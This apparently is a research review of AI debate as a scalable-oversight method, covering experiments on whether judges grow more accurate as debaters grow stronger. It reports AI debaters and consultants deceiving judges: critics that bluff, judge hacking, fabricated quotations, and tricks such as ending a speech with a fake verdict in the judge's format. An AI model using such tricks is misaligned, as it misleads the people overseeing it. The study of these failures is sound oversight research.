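A judge might be right nine times out of ten because the debaters haven't yet discovered its blind spots. Better debaters would lower that score, and the theorems would still be true. A judge might also do badly because it misreads simple quotations, in which case we still wouldn't know whether honesty would win with a better judge.

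The experiments also differ from the games that theorists analysed, as the experimenters often point out. Khan and colleagues note that in the 2018 proposal the judge has to check only one small part of the argument to settle the debate, while their own judges read the full transcript. Their results show that reading whole debates can help, but their experiments don't test whether checking one part is enough.

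Another difference is whether debaters are assigned a side. Kenton and colleagues point out that the earlier training studies on the reading test, by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues, assigned sides, so those studies can't show whether a model free to argue for any answer would learn to give the true one.

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues does let the proposer choose, but it departs from the theory by having the judge decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, even if the reasoning behind it is bad. In the arithmetic example, Alice lost as soon as the judge found a false step. In this study, a judge who finds a false step must still decide whether the answer is right, and may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this takes away some of debate's theoretical advantage.

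Kenton and colleagues say the method can be working correctly even if the critic lies, because developers would use only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A lying critic would disappoint anyone who hoped, as Irving and colleagues did, that both agents would tell the truth, but it doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem.

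On this view, researchers should ask narrower questions. Elasky and colleagues, for example, ask when a critic helps a weak judge, and find that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Irving similarly asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge. In the story experiments they have information the judge lacks, but on other tasks they might be better at reasoning.

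This approach could protect the theory from every bad result, since its defenders can always blame a premise. To avoid that, they have to say in advance which premise an experiment tests and what result would count against it.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can accept every theorem and still doubt that anyone should rely on the guarantee, partly because players may never reach a game's equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. But two players who keep switching to whatever beats the other's last move will go round in circles forever. Debate is a much more complicated game, and its players could get stuck in similar ways.

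In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate and saw almost no learning. They conclude that a protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving models a way to learn that equilibrium. They argue that poor breakdowns of the question made the feedback noisier, which made it harder for the estimator to learn good probabilities and so left the prover with little to learn from.

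Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the framework. They also say that the failures are structural and not merely due to the models being too small. This second claim seems too strong, because their debates were shallow and their computing budget was small. Training also hardly changed the prover, so the results are weak evidence of where successful training would lead. Still, anyone who wants to use the guarantee has to show that training gets close to equilibrium, and in this case it apparently didn't.

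Sceptics can also find support in the most encouraging training study. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They had to limit the length of the critic's replies, and they worry that the limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors. The theorems assume that the judge decides the final claim correctly, so a critic who tries harder can't defeat a true answer that the other side defends perfectly. With a real judge, a critic who tries harder may just find better ways to mislead it.

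Critics of debate also argue that if debaters become much stronger than today's, something other than the truth may mostly decide who wins. A weak debater may need the truth on its side to convince a person of a complicated claim, such as that running a certain AI program would be unsafe. A strong enough debater might be able to convince the same person of the claim or its opposite about equally easily.

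Competition between the debaters doesn't necessarily correct for a judge's systematic bias. If shoppers expect a lollipop to give them three times as much pleasure as it does, competition will keep the price close to the cost of production, but manufacturers will still make too many lollipops because they respond to what shoppers want to buy. Similarly, competition in a debate pushes both sides toward the most persuasive arguments they can find, so if the judge is biased, the debaters will exploit that bias.

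False claims can also be short and attractive when the correction is long. If an honest debater needs a textbook's worth of economics to explain why a popular policy won't work, the other side can attack any part of that explanation. In the 2018 proposal, a debate follows one line of dispute, so the honest side doesn't have to present the whole explanation. This solves part of the problem, but only if the judge can decide the final point in dispute.

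After Michael's talk, someone raised a version of this objection, asking whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation. He replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation, and that judges could refuse to accept arguments from debaters who break agreed rules of good faith. This seems right for tricks that a judge recognises once somebody explains them, but it is less helpful for a bias that remains after the explanation.

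The argument about very strong debaters is speculative, and nobody knows how strong they would have to be before it applied. But the upward trend in the experiments doesn't refute it, because judges' accuracy could rise with debaters' skill over the range that researchers have tested and then fall beyond it. Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge and draw out the debate.

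### Where the readings disagree

The three readings differ on four points that experiments can address:

1. **What the strength trend shows.** The supportive reading needs judges to improve because true answers are easier to defend. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the verdicts, so judges might be improving for some other reason, such as better quotations from both sides.
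2. **Whether the trend survives without hidden information.** A debater who has read the story can help the judge just by quoting it. Supervising a more capable system requires debate to help when the judge can see everything and still can't work out the answer.
3. **What training does to honesty.** A proposer may become more accurate while its critic learns to bluff. Whether that supports the theory depends on whether honesty has to win in the answers alone or in the whole debate.
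4. **Whether training reaches equilibrium.** The guarantee applies only near an equilibrium, and a stable win rate doesn't prove that the players are there.

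## Whether judges grow more accurate as debaters grow stronger

The first debate studies on the QuALITY stories found that debate did not make human judges more accurate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one written argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges could also skim the story, for 90 seconds in the single-turn study and for up to five minutes in the two-turn study. Later researchers withheld the story, so the judge had only the debaters' arguments and quotations. All the positive results below come from that design.

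### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the strongest available in 2023. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Between February and August of that year, they collected 413 debates and consultancies. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge decided when to stop and incurred a small penalty for every extra round.

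When the debaters and consultants were people, judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The consultants quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. A consultant who defended the false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to get that evidence from the dishonest debater, because the opponent has a strong incentive to supply it.

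The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in the same protocol. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the false answer and only 74% if it defended the true one. It was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% when people debated.

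On average, judges who heard GPT-4 did worse than if they had given each answer 50% and stopped immediately, which would have scored −1 under the scoring rule. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions.

Michael and colleagues see the start of a trend in these numbers. When skilled people replace GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises by six points in debate and falls by six in consultancy. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only two levels of skill, neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill. The team also ran the conditions at different times, adding consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July.

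Their error analysis gives another reason to expect judges to grow more accurate as debaters grow stronger. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left useful evidence in the story unused, and a better debater would have found it. But Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would improve too, and they worry that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. A study with a fixed group of human debaters can't settle this, because it can't increase their skill and measure the effect.

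### An early training run with no clear trend

To make debaters stronger for *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to win debates. Earlier attempts at the company had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents, so this time each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument received an equal penalty.

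Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, and best-of-N sampling improved them further. The judge was also a version of Claude 2, and Radhakrishnan trained it alongside the debaters to predict the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps.

The gain comes from training the judge and isn't evidence that stronger debaters help, since each figure averages over all the debaters, weak and strong. Radhakrishnan plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong effect, and suggests that the models weren't capable enough yet.

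Two features of the design may also have hidden an effect. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could not refute anything specific. The questions also left less room for improvement than those in later studies. A judge who saw no arguments already answered about 67% of them correctly, and before any judge training, the debates raised accuracy by only about six points.

Radhakrishnan found that judges were much less accurate when the two debaters differed in strength. This fits the arithmetic example, where Bob almost never catches Alice if he can't do the sums.

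### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to vary debater strength over a wide range. They built twenty debaters from four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Within each model, they varied strength through best-of-N sampling and by having another model criticise an argument, which the debater then rewrote.

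To choose among N arguments, GPT-4-Turbo was shown each one beside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right, and it estimated how likely the debater's answer was to be correct. The argument with the highest estimate went into the debate.

Each of the twenty debaters then played four matches against other debaters on 291 questions, and the results determined their ratings. To measure accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Debates lasted three rounds and ran to at most 900 words. The word limit mattered because model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Model judges also favoured an answer because of its position, so they read every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

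With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and N set to sixteen, the results were as follows:

| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 48% | 60% |
| a consultant | 54% | 78% |
| a debate | 76% | 88% |
| the whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

The human figures come from 953 judgements by 21 judges on 47 questions, except for the question-alone baseline, which Khan and colleagues measured on a separate set of questions. They selected the judges from a larger group based on agreement between judges and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant, both when judges read a finished transcript and when they could ask questions during the exchange. Asking questions didn't make debate judges more accurate.

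Across the twenty debaters, judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were rated higher, and this held with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. With consultants, judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. The table doesn't show these trends because it compares methods at a single level of debater strength.

Khan and colleagues attribute the upward curve to the growing advantage of the side with the true answer. They measured this advantage by giving each debater two further ratings, one for defending the true answer and one for defending the false one. A model can get better at defending false answers too, and judges will still become more accurate if it improves more at defending true ones.

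There are reasons to be careful with the upward curve. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the debaters were adapting to the model that would score them. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select the arguments instead, accuracy was lower and its link with debater strength was weaker. Arnesen and colleagues add that the trend's direction is ambiguous among the strongest debaters in the study, those at the level of GPT-4. These debaters matter most for predicting what even better ones would do.

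The evidence from human judges is thinner. Khan and colleagues tested people on two weaker debaters in addition to their best one, and people were less accurate with both. The debaters' ratings, which came from model judges, were 141 for the best one, 79 for a version of Claude 2.1, and −60 for a version of GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with the two weaker debaters despite the 139-point gap between them, so these ratings seem to be only a rough guide to what persuades people. The weaker debaters also argued about different questions, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

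The two studies differ on how reliable confident human judges were. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were somewhat underconfident, and on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

### What the stronger debaters did differently

On this task, good debaters are largely those that find the right passages. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters quoted more of the story and used longer quotations, while weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. When they removed parts of the debate, model judges were most accurate with only the quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore on balance helped the debater with the false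 answer.

Human judges showed a similar pattern. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the true answer had chosen its quotations badly. Of the judges who replied to a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Even the null result from 2022 fits this pattern, because Parrish and colleagues found that excerpts from the story helped their judges, but adding written arguments to the excerpts didn't help them any further.

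Extra rounds of debate, which the theorems mainly rely on, did little to help the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study. These judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones became noticeably less accurate as debates went on.

### A small replication

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code from Khan and colleagues' study on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and without best-of-N sampling. The judge answered 40% of the questions correctly with no help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story each question was about.

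With only 40 questions, the figure for debate could easily be off by ten points in either direction, so it is consistent with the original 76%. The gap between debate and no help is much too large to be due to chance, so Fleming's result supports the claim that debate helps on this task. It isn't evidence for or against the trend, because all the debaters were equally strong.

### Why consultancy got worse

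Fleming's numbers also help explain the downward curve for consultancy. The judge sided with the consultant in 39 of the 40 cases where it was right and 27 of the 40 where it was wrong, or 82.5% of the time overall. Since the consultant was wrong in half the cases, a judge who agreed with it that often had to make many mistakes.

Suppose the judge sides with the consultant in a share w of all cases, where w is at least half. Even if the judge accepts every true answer, the remaining agreement has to come from false ones, and its accuracy can be at most 150% − w. The limits work out like this:

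| How often the judge sides with the consultant | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 72% | 78% |
| 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

Fleming's judge was right in 52 of the 80 consultancies, or 65%, which is close to its limit of 67.5%. (Fleming's table gives an average of 57.5%, which doesn't match the two rows it averages.) The judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, according to Arnesen and colleagues, so its accuracy with them had to be below 60%.

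The downward curve is thus partly built into the measurement. A consultant's strength is its win rate, and once a judge is inclined to agree with the consultant, a higher win rate lowers the best accuracy the judge can reach. Khan and colleagues include this limit when they fit their line, by adding a point with a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. Debate has no such limit because one copy's win is the other copy's loss, so the win rate in these debates is always 50%, however persuasive the model becomes.

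The consultancy result still matters. It is bad news if an AI system without an opponent can talk its supervisor into nearly anything, and Khan and colleagues found that most of the improvement in persuasiveness went to consultants with false answers. (Those with true answers were already winning most of the time and had less to gain.) But the contrast between a rising curve for debate and a falling curve for consultancy is less impressive than it looks, and a fairer comparison needs a judge who is less ready to agree.

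### A less gullible judge

A group at New York University set out to build one. Its preliminary report, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), describes how easily GPT-4-Turbo could be fooled as a judge. When a debater with the false answer began and ended its speech by restating the question with that answer, the judge's error rate rose by ten percentage points. Ending the speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format worked just as well.

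The group fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on verdicts that people had given in the two earlier studies, not on the correct answers, so it learned to imitate people's conclusions. Its accuracy on debates rose from 69% to 74%, both tricks stopped working, and it no longer leaned towards the consultant.

The group also added two stronger versions of consultancy, in order to find out which part of debate does the work:

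- In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer. The judge scores the two arguments separately, and the researchers combine the scores.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both arguments side by side, as in a debate, but each consultant trained to persuade a judge who hears only one side.

For the preliminary report, the group tested sixteen debaters by running four models at four best-of-N settings each. The weakest model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the other three were versions of Mixtral with increasing amounts of training. In every debate, each side gave one speech without seeing the other's.

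Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, although the trend was noisy. But double consultancy showed almost the same trend, and its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of debate (p = 0.38). Even in ordinary consultancy, accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as consultants grew stronger, whereas Khan and colleagues had found a steep fall. The group attributes this difference to its less gullible judge.

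The preliminary report therefore reproduced the trend without its supposed cause. This didn't surprise samarnesen, because in a debate with one speech per side, the judge sees exactly what it would see in a double consultancy, and only the speakers' training differs. The report concludes that any benefit of debate should appear in longer debates or with more capable models, and that studies without baselines such as double consultancy can produce positive results that don't support debate in particular.

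### Training debaters to win

Later in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues, from the same group, ran debates with two speeches per side. They used a single small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that could read the full stories. They started with supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate transcripts of the human debates from 2023 and of GPT-4's debates from Khan and colleagues' study. They then trained it through self-play with a modified form of direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model two possible outputs and makes it more likely to produce the better one. It worked like this:

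1. The model writes two versions of its opening speech. For each version, the debate continues, and the model writes two versions of its second speech. This gives four finished debates.
2. The judge reads each finished debate and gives a probability that the model's side is correct. A speech's score is the average of these probabilities over the debates that contain it.
3. The difference between two scores sets how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the target is 1/(1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))). A speech that scores 70% against one that scores 50% gets a target of about 80%, and two equally good speeches get a target of 50%.
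4. Training moves the model toward these targets, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The third step modifies the standard method, which records only which speech was better, so that a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. Arnesen and colleagues did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. They used a similar method to train consultants, which try to persuade the judge without an opponent.

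The fully trained debater beat the version from before self-play 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the earlier one (p < 10⁻⁶). The consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge went from agreeing with them 36% of the time to about half the time, but its accuracy with them didn't change. At those rates of agreement, the limit in the table above can't explain why accuracy stayed flat, so this is a better comparison than the one in Khan and colleagues' study.

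The extra baselines show where debate's advantage over consultancy comes from. These are averages over all stages of training:

| Method | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| single consultancy | 68% | |
| ensembled consultancy | 72% | an argument for the other answer |
| double consultancy | 75% | seeing both arguments together |
| debate | 77% | training against an opponent and replying to it |

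Letting the judge hear both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate, and only the other two depend on the debaters facing each other. Verdicts were also as accurate after single-speech debates as after two-speech debates, so the replies apparently contributed very little.

### What changed between the two reports

Double consultancy showed the same trend as debate in the preliminary report but no upward trend in the later paper. A second speech made no difference to accuracy, which counts against the obvious explanation for the change, that the later debates were longer, as the group had hoped.

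The difference seems more likely to come from how the group varied strength. In the preliminary report, the stronger debaters were mostly bigger models, models with more training data, or models that could choose among more drafts. All of these would help a model write a good argument with or without an opponent, which would explain why double consultancy improved too. In the later paper, the debaters were all versions of one model from different stages of its training, so they differed mainly in how long they had practised winning debates. The consultants had practised persuading a judge without an opponent, which made them more persuasive but not more useful.

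The behaviour of the trained models supports this explanation. Arnesen and colleagues report that the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version before self-play, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer (though that drop was barely statistically significant). They also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its judgements of which debaters were stronger had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Apparently the debaters had learned something that works on more than one judge, while much of what the consultants had learned was specific to the judge they trained with.

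So an opponent may matter mostly during training, by making tricks less likely to succeed, and much less when the judge reads the debate. This is a reasonable reading of two studies with different designs, but an experiment that changed only the source of the debaters' strength would test it much better.

### How far the trend reaches

When judges answer two-option questions about short stories they can't read, it is fairly well established that they become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Two teams found this with different models and different ways of making debaters stronger, and Google DeepMind's 2024 study also found a smaller effect of debater strength. Evidence that human judges benefit in the same way is much weaker, and it isn't established that debaters have to respond to each other for the trend to appear.

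Where it has been measured, the effect is also small. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had to improve by about 270 rating points, equivalent to a win rate of 82.5%, to make the judge four percentage points more accurate. The strongest debaters in these studies were GPT-4-Turbo choosing among sixteen drafts and university students, and Khan and colleagues found no further gain in skill from increasing the number of drafts to thirty-two. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those of 2026, so judge accuracy may not keep rising with debater skill for current systems.

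| Study | How strength varied | Range covered | Trend for debate | Trend for consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4 or skilled people | two levels | up, 78% to 84%, not significant | down, 80% to 74%, not significant |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, model judge | reinforcement learning and best-of-N | Claude 2 over 50 training steps, N up to 16 | no strong effect | not tested |
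| Khan and colleagues, model judges | four models, best-of-N, criticism and rewriting | twenty debaters, at least 200 rating points | up | down, partly built into the measure |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | three debaters from the same set | about 200 rating points | up, but no difference between the two weaker debaters | no trend reported |
| samarnesen, model judge | model, training data, preference optimisation, best-of-N | sixteen debaters | up, noisy | single: flat to up; double: nearly the same as debate |
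| Arnesen and colleagues, model judge | stages of self-play training | one model, about 270 rating points | up by 4 points | single: flat; double: no upward trend |

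## Whether that trend is evidence for the theory

The theorems describe perfect or nearly perfect play, but the debaters in these studies were far from perfect. Arnesen and colleagues still take a positive trend as evidence that debate will keep favouring the truth as AI systems advance. Whether they are right depends on how likely judges would have been to improve even if honesty doesn't win in the end.

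### What the theorems imply about the curve

If the premises hold, the theorems imply that the curve ends at or near the right answer. They don't determine its path, and it could even fall on the way.

Suppose three pairs of debaters play the arithmetic game with eight numbers, and Alice always lies about the total. In the first pair, both players are weak. Alice states halves that don't add up to her total, and the judge catches her every time. In the second pair, Alice has learned to state halves that add up, but Bob still guesses which half to dispute, so he catches her one time in four. In the third pair, Bob can do the sums and always catches her. The judge's accuracy goes from 100% to 25% and back to 100%, even though the judge never adds wrongly and honesty wins this game under perfect play. A researcher who tested only the first two pairs would have found that stronger debaters made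 the judge less accurate.

A rise doesn't establish the guarantee either, because the debaters may not yet be strong enough to find the judge's blind spots.

So the trend can only shift probabilities. How far it should shift them depends on how likely a rise is if the premises hold, compared with how likely it is if at least one of them fails. Suppose these chances are 80% and 60%. Their ratio is 4/3, so someone who gave the guarantee even odds of applying should move from 50% to 57%. If the second chance were only 20%, the ratio would be 4, and the same person should move to 80%.

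The first number is probably fairly high, though the arithmetic example shows why it isn't close to 100%. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which depends on what else could make the curve rise.

### Other reasons judges might improve

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the judge became more accurate because debaters quoted more of the hidden story, even if their arguments added nothing. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters did quote far more as they improved. In a preliminary study from the same group, samarnesen tried to measure how much the quotations had improved by showing them to GPT-4-Turbo without the arguments and asking which answer they best supported. It chose the answer the debater was defending only 59% to 72% of the time, and the model trained to win debates did only slightly better than the others. This is only weak evidence against the quotation explanation,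 because a reader may need the surrounding argument to see what a quotation proves.

A better test would keep the quotations the same and vary only how the debaters argue from them. If judges still became more accurate with stronger debaters, the improvement would have to come from the arguing. Another test would be to let the judge read the story.

The software that checks quotations also does part of the opponent's job in the theory, which is to expose false claims. Khan and colleagues concede that without it, a debater with the false answer could invent a version of the story that supports it, and the judge could not find out.

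A second possibility is that language models defend false answers badly because developers have trained them to be truthful. The true side's advantage would then come from that training, and might not appear in models without it. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility and say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models.

There is some evidence that a model's beliefs affect how well it argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models for their view of each question five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model as the judge, and were more persuasive when they defended their original view.

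Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But these questions have no agreed right answer, so the advantage can't come from the truth being easier to defend. It has to come from something about the models. (They weren't simply making less effort against their own views, since another model rated those arguments as the better written ones.)

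Still, this handicap can explain a rising curve only if it grows as debaters get stronger. That could have happened in Khan and colleagues' comparison, where the strongest models might also have had the most training in honesty. It is less plausible for Arnesen and colleagues' debaters, which were all versions of one model. Self-play rewarded that model for persuading the judge regardless of whether its side was true, so training should, if anything, have reduced the handicap. Experiments with debaters that have had no training in honesty, or have been trained to deceive, would settle whether the handicap explains the trend.

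The third possibility is that Arnesen and colleagues' judge, which was trained on the verdicts of people who were usually right, had picked up cues that go with right answers on this particular test. However, the same judge scored every version of the debater. Its training could have made it more accurate across all versions, but could have produced the upward trend only if later debaters showed more of those cues when they defended the right answer.

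Khan and colleagues found the rise in accuracy with three judges not trained on debates, so training the judge can't be the general explanation. Arnesen and colleagues also checked their results with an untrained model, but they compared how the two judges ranked the debaters by strength. Both judges could agree on that ranking and still be wrong about the answers. Plotting the untrained judge's accuracy against debater strength would be a more useful check.

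Perhaps any two opposed texts would help judges, whether or not their writers had ever faced an opponent. Double consultancy is the right baseline for testing this, but the two New York University studies got conflicting results with it. Judges improved with stronger double consultants in the preliminary study but not in the later one.

The judge's prior knowledge is less of a problem for the trend than for other debate results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes a good case that researchers have to measure the judge's beliefs before the debate, or they may credit debate with knowledge the judge already had. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (the fall was not quite statistically significant). But a judge's prior knowledge doesn't depend on who is debating, so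 it can't easily explain the trend, and judges start with almost no knowledge of the QuALITY stories.

### What judge accuracy measures

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing debate with consultancy. If the aim is to train honest models, the comparison should be about whether a model gets more reward for telling the truth.

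They give an extreme example in which an AI system chooses any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without overseeing anything, and the system would be rewarded just as much for lying.

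Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares two runs of the procedure. In the first, the agent argues for the true answer, and p is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the second, the agent argues for the false answer, and q is the probability the judge then gives to that one. The score is log p − log q (using natural logarithms), and it is positive when the agent does better by arguing for the true answer. If p is 80% and q is 60%, the score is about 0.29.

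In consultancy, p and q come from two separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 100%. The same score can therefore go with very different levels of accuracy:

| Procedure and judge | p | q | Right verdicts in the two runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consultancy, trusting judge | 80% | 60% | 1 of 2 | 0.29 |
| consultancy, wary judge | 60% | 45% | 2 of 2 | 0.29 |
| consultancy, judge who believes anything | 100% | 100% | 1 of 2 | 0 |
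| debate | 80% | 20% | 2 of 2 | 1.39 |

The trusting judge gets the second run wrong because it gives the false answer 60%, while the wary judge gets both runs right. But the consultant gains equally from honesty with either judge, because 80/60 and 60/45 are the same ratio.

Debate works differently if copies of one model debate and speak at the same time. The judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we call the agent, so q is always 100% − p. The score then depends on p alone, and it is positive exactly when the judge favours the true answer. In this kind of debate, accuracy is a good guide to the reward for honesty. In consultancy, it partly measures how trusting the judge is, so the usual comparison sets two different quantities side by side. (Accuracy is still the right measure for someone who just wants a correct verdict.)

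Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues then tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. But the score was 1.24 when the judge had no arguments to read, so most of the reward for honesty in debate came from the judge's ability to answer the problems unaided.

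They also report that the score rose with the debaters' strength, and present this as a replication of Khan and colleagues' trend. I would give this little weight because they tested only five debaters, and the result has two further problems.

The same rise appeared when the judge read a single argument from an agent with no opponent. No theorem covers that procedure, so judges can evidently improve with stronger agents for reasons unrelated to the theory.

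The other problem is that the study measures strength by the reward an agent can expect if it tends to choose the side with the higher reward. When copies of one model debate simultaneously, this expected reward depends only on how confident the judge is. In the logarithmic version with standard settings, it rises from −0.67 to −0.33 as the judge's probability for the true answer goes from 60% to 90%, while the score difference rises from 0.41 to 2.20. So as long as the judge leans toward the truth, the two measures rise together almost by definition. Khan and colleagues' ratings don't have this problem, because they come from matches between different models on a separate set of questions.

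### The contrast with consultancy

Defenders of debate can reply that judges improved with stronger debaters but not with stronger consultants, who argue without an opponent. If judges were only picking up on cues, or if false answers were generally harder to argue for, we would expect some of the same improvement with consultants. This makes the difference between debate and consultancy harder to explain away than the rise in debate alone.

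This is a good reply, but its strength depends on which form of consultancy the defenders mean. Khan and colleagues compare debate with a single consultant, so the measurement objection applies to their result. Arnesen and colleagues' comparison with double consultancy is the defenders' best evidence because it avoids the objection. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sides in one transcript and gives a single pair of probabilities, just as in a debate.

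It is still one result with one small model, and the preliminary study didn't find it. The difference between a flat trend and a rise of four percentage points isn't conclusive, since the flat trend could be a rise too small to detect. Comparing the two slopes directly would be a stronger test.

The contrast also supports a slightly different claim from the one the theorems make. In the theorems, honesty wins because the opponent attacks false claims in front of the judge, but in this study the opponent seems to have mattered mostly during training.

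### Stronger in what sense

Whether judges improve may also depend on what makes the debaters stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied general capability. They measured it by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Thirteen models took turns as debaters and judges on twenty questions from each of four tests.

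On three of the tests, including QuALITY, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were neither better nor worse at getting past the judge. On the fourth, capability made little difference to either role. With the judge held fixed, the curve was therefore roughly flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. The result is compatible with the earlier rise, since a generally capable model isn't necessarily optimised to win debates. It shows that a rise isn't automatic, though twenty questions per test are too few to detect a small one.

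Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which then checked a stronger one still, and so on. For a total gap of 400 rating points, they get 51.7% for debate, the study's best-known figure for that game, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite debate's rate as the highest of those tested, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in debate and almost never in the other games. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because only 274 points separated the weakest model from the strongest.

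### Beyond the tested range

Even if we knew that judges had improved because the truth was easier to defend, we wouldn't know whether the same would hold for much stronger debaters.

Suppose, as an invented example, that debater strength is s and the log-odds of a correct verdict (the logarithm of the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones) are 0.3 × s. In one world this holds for every s. In a second world it holds only up to s = 4, and above that the log-odds fall, following 1.2 − 0.3 × (s − 4).

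| Debater strength | Accuracy in the first world | Accuracy in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 82% | 71% |
| 6 | 86% | 65% |
| 8 | 92% | 50% |

Results from debaters with s at or below 4 are equally likely in both worlds, so even a million more debates in that range wouldn't help tell the worlds apart. About a hundred questions at s = 5 would give a fairly good idea of which world we are in. Researchers testing the theory would therefore learn more from somewhat stronger debaters than from more debates with the same ones.

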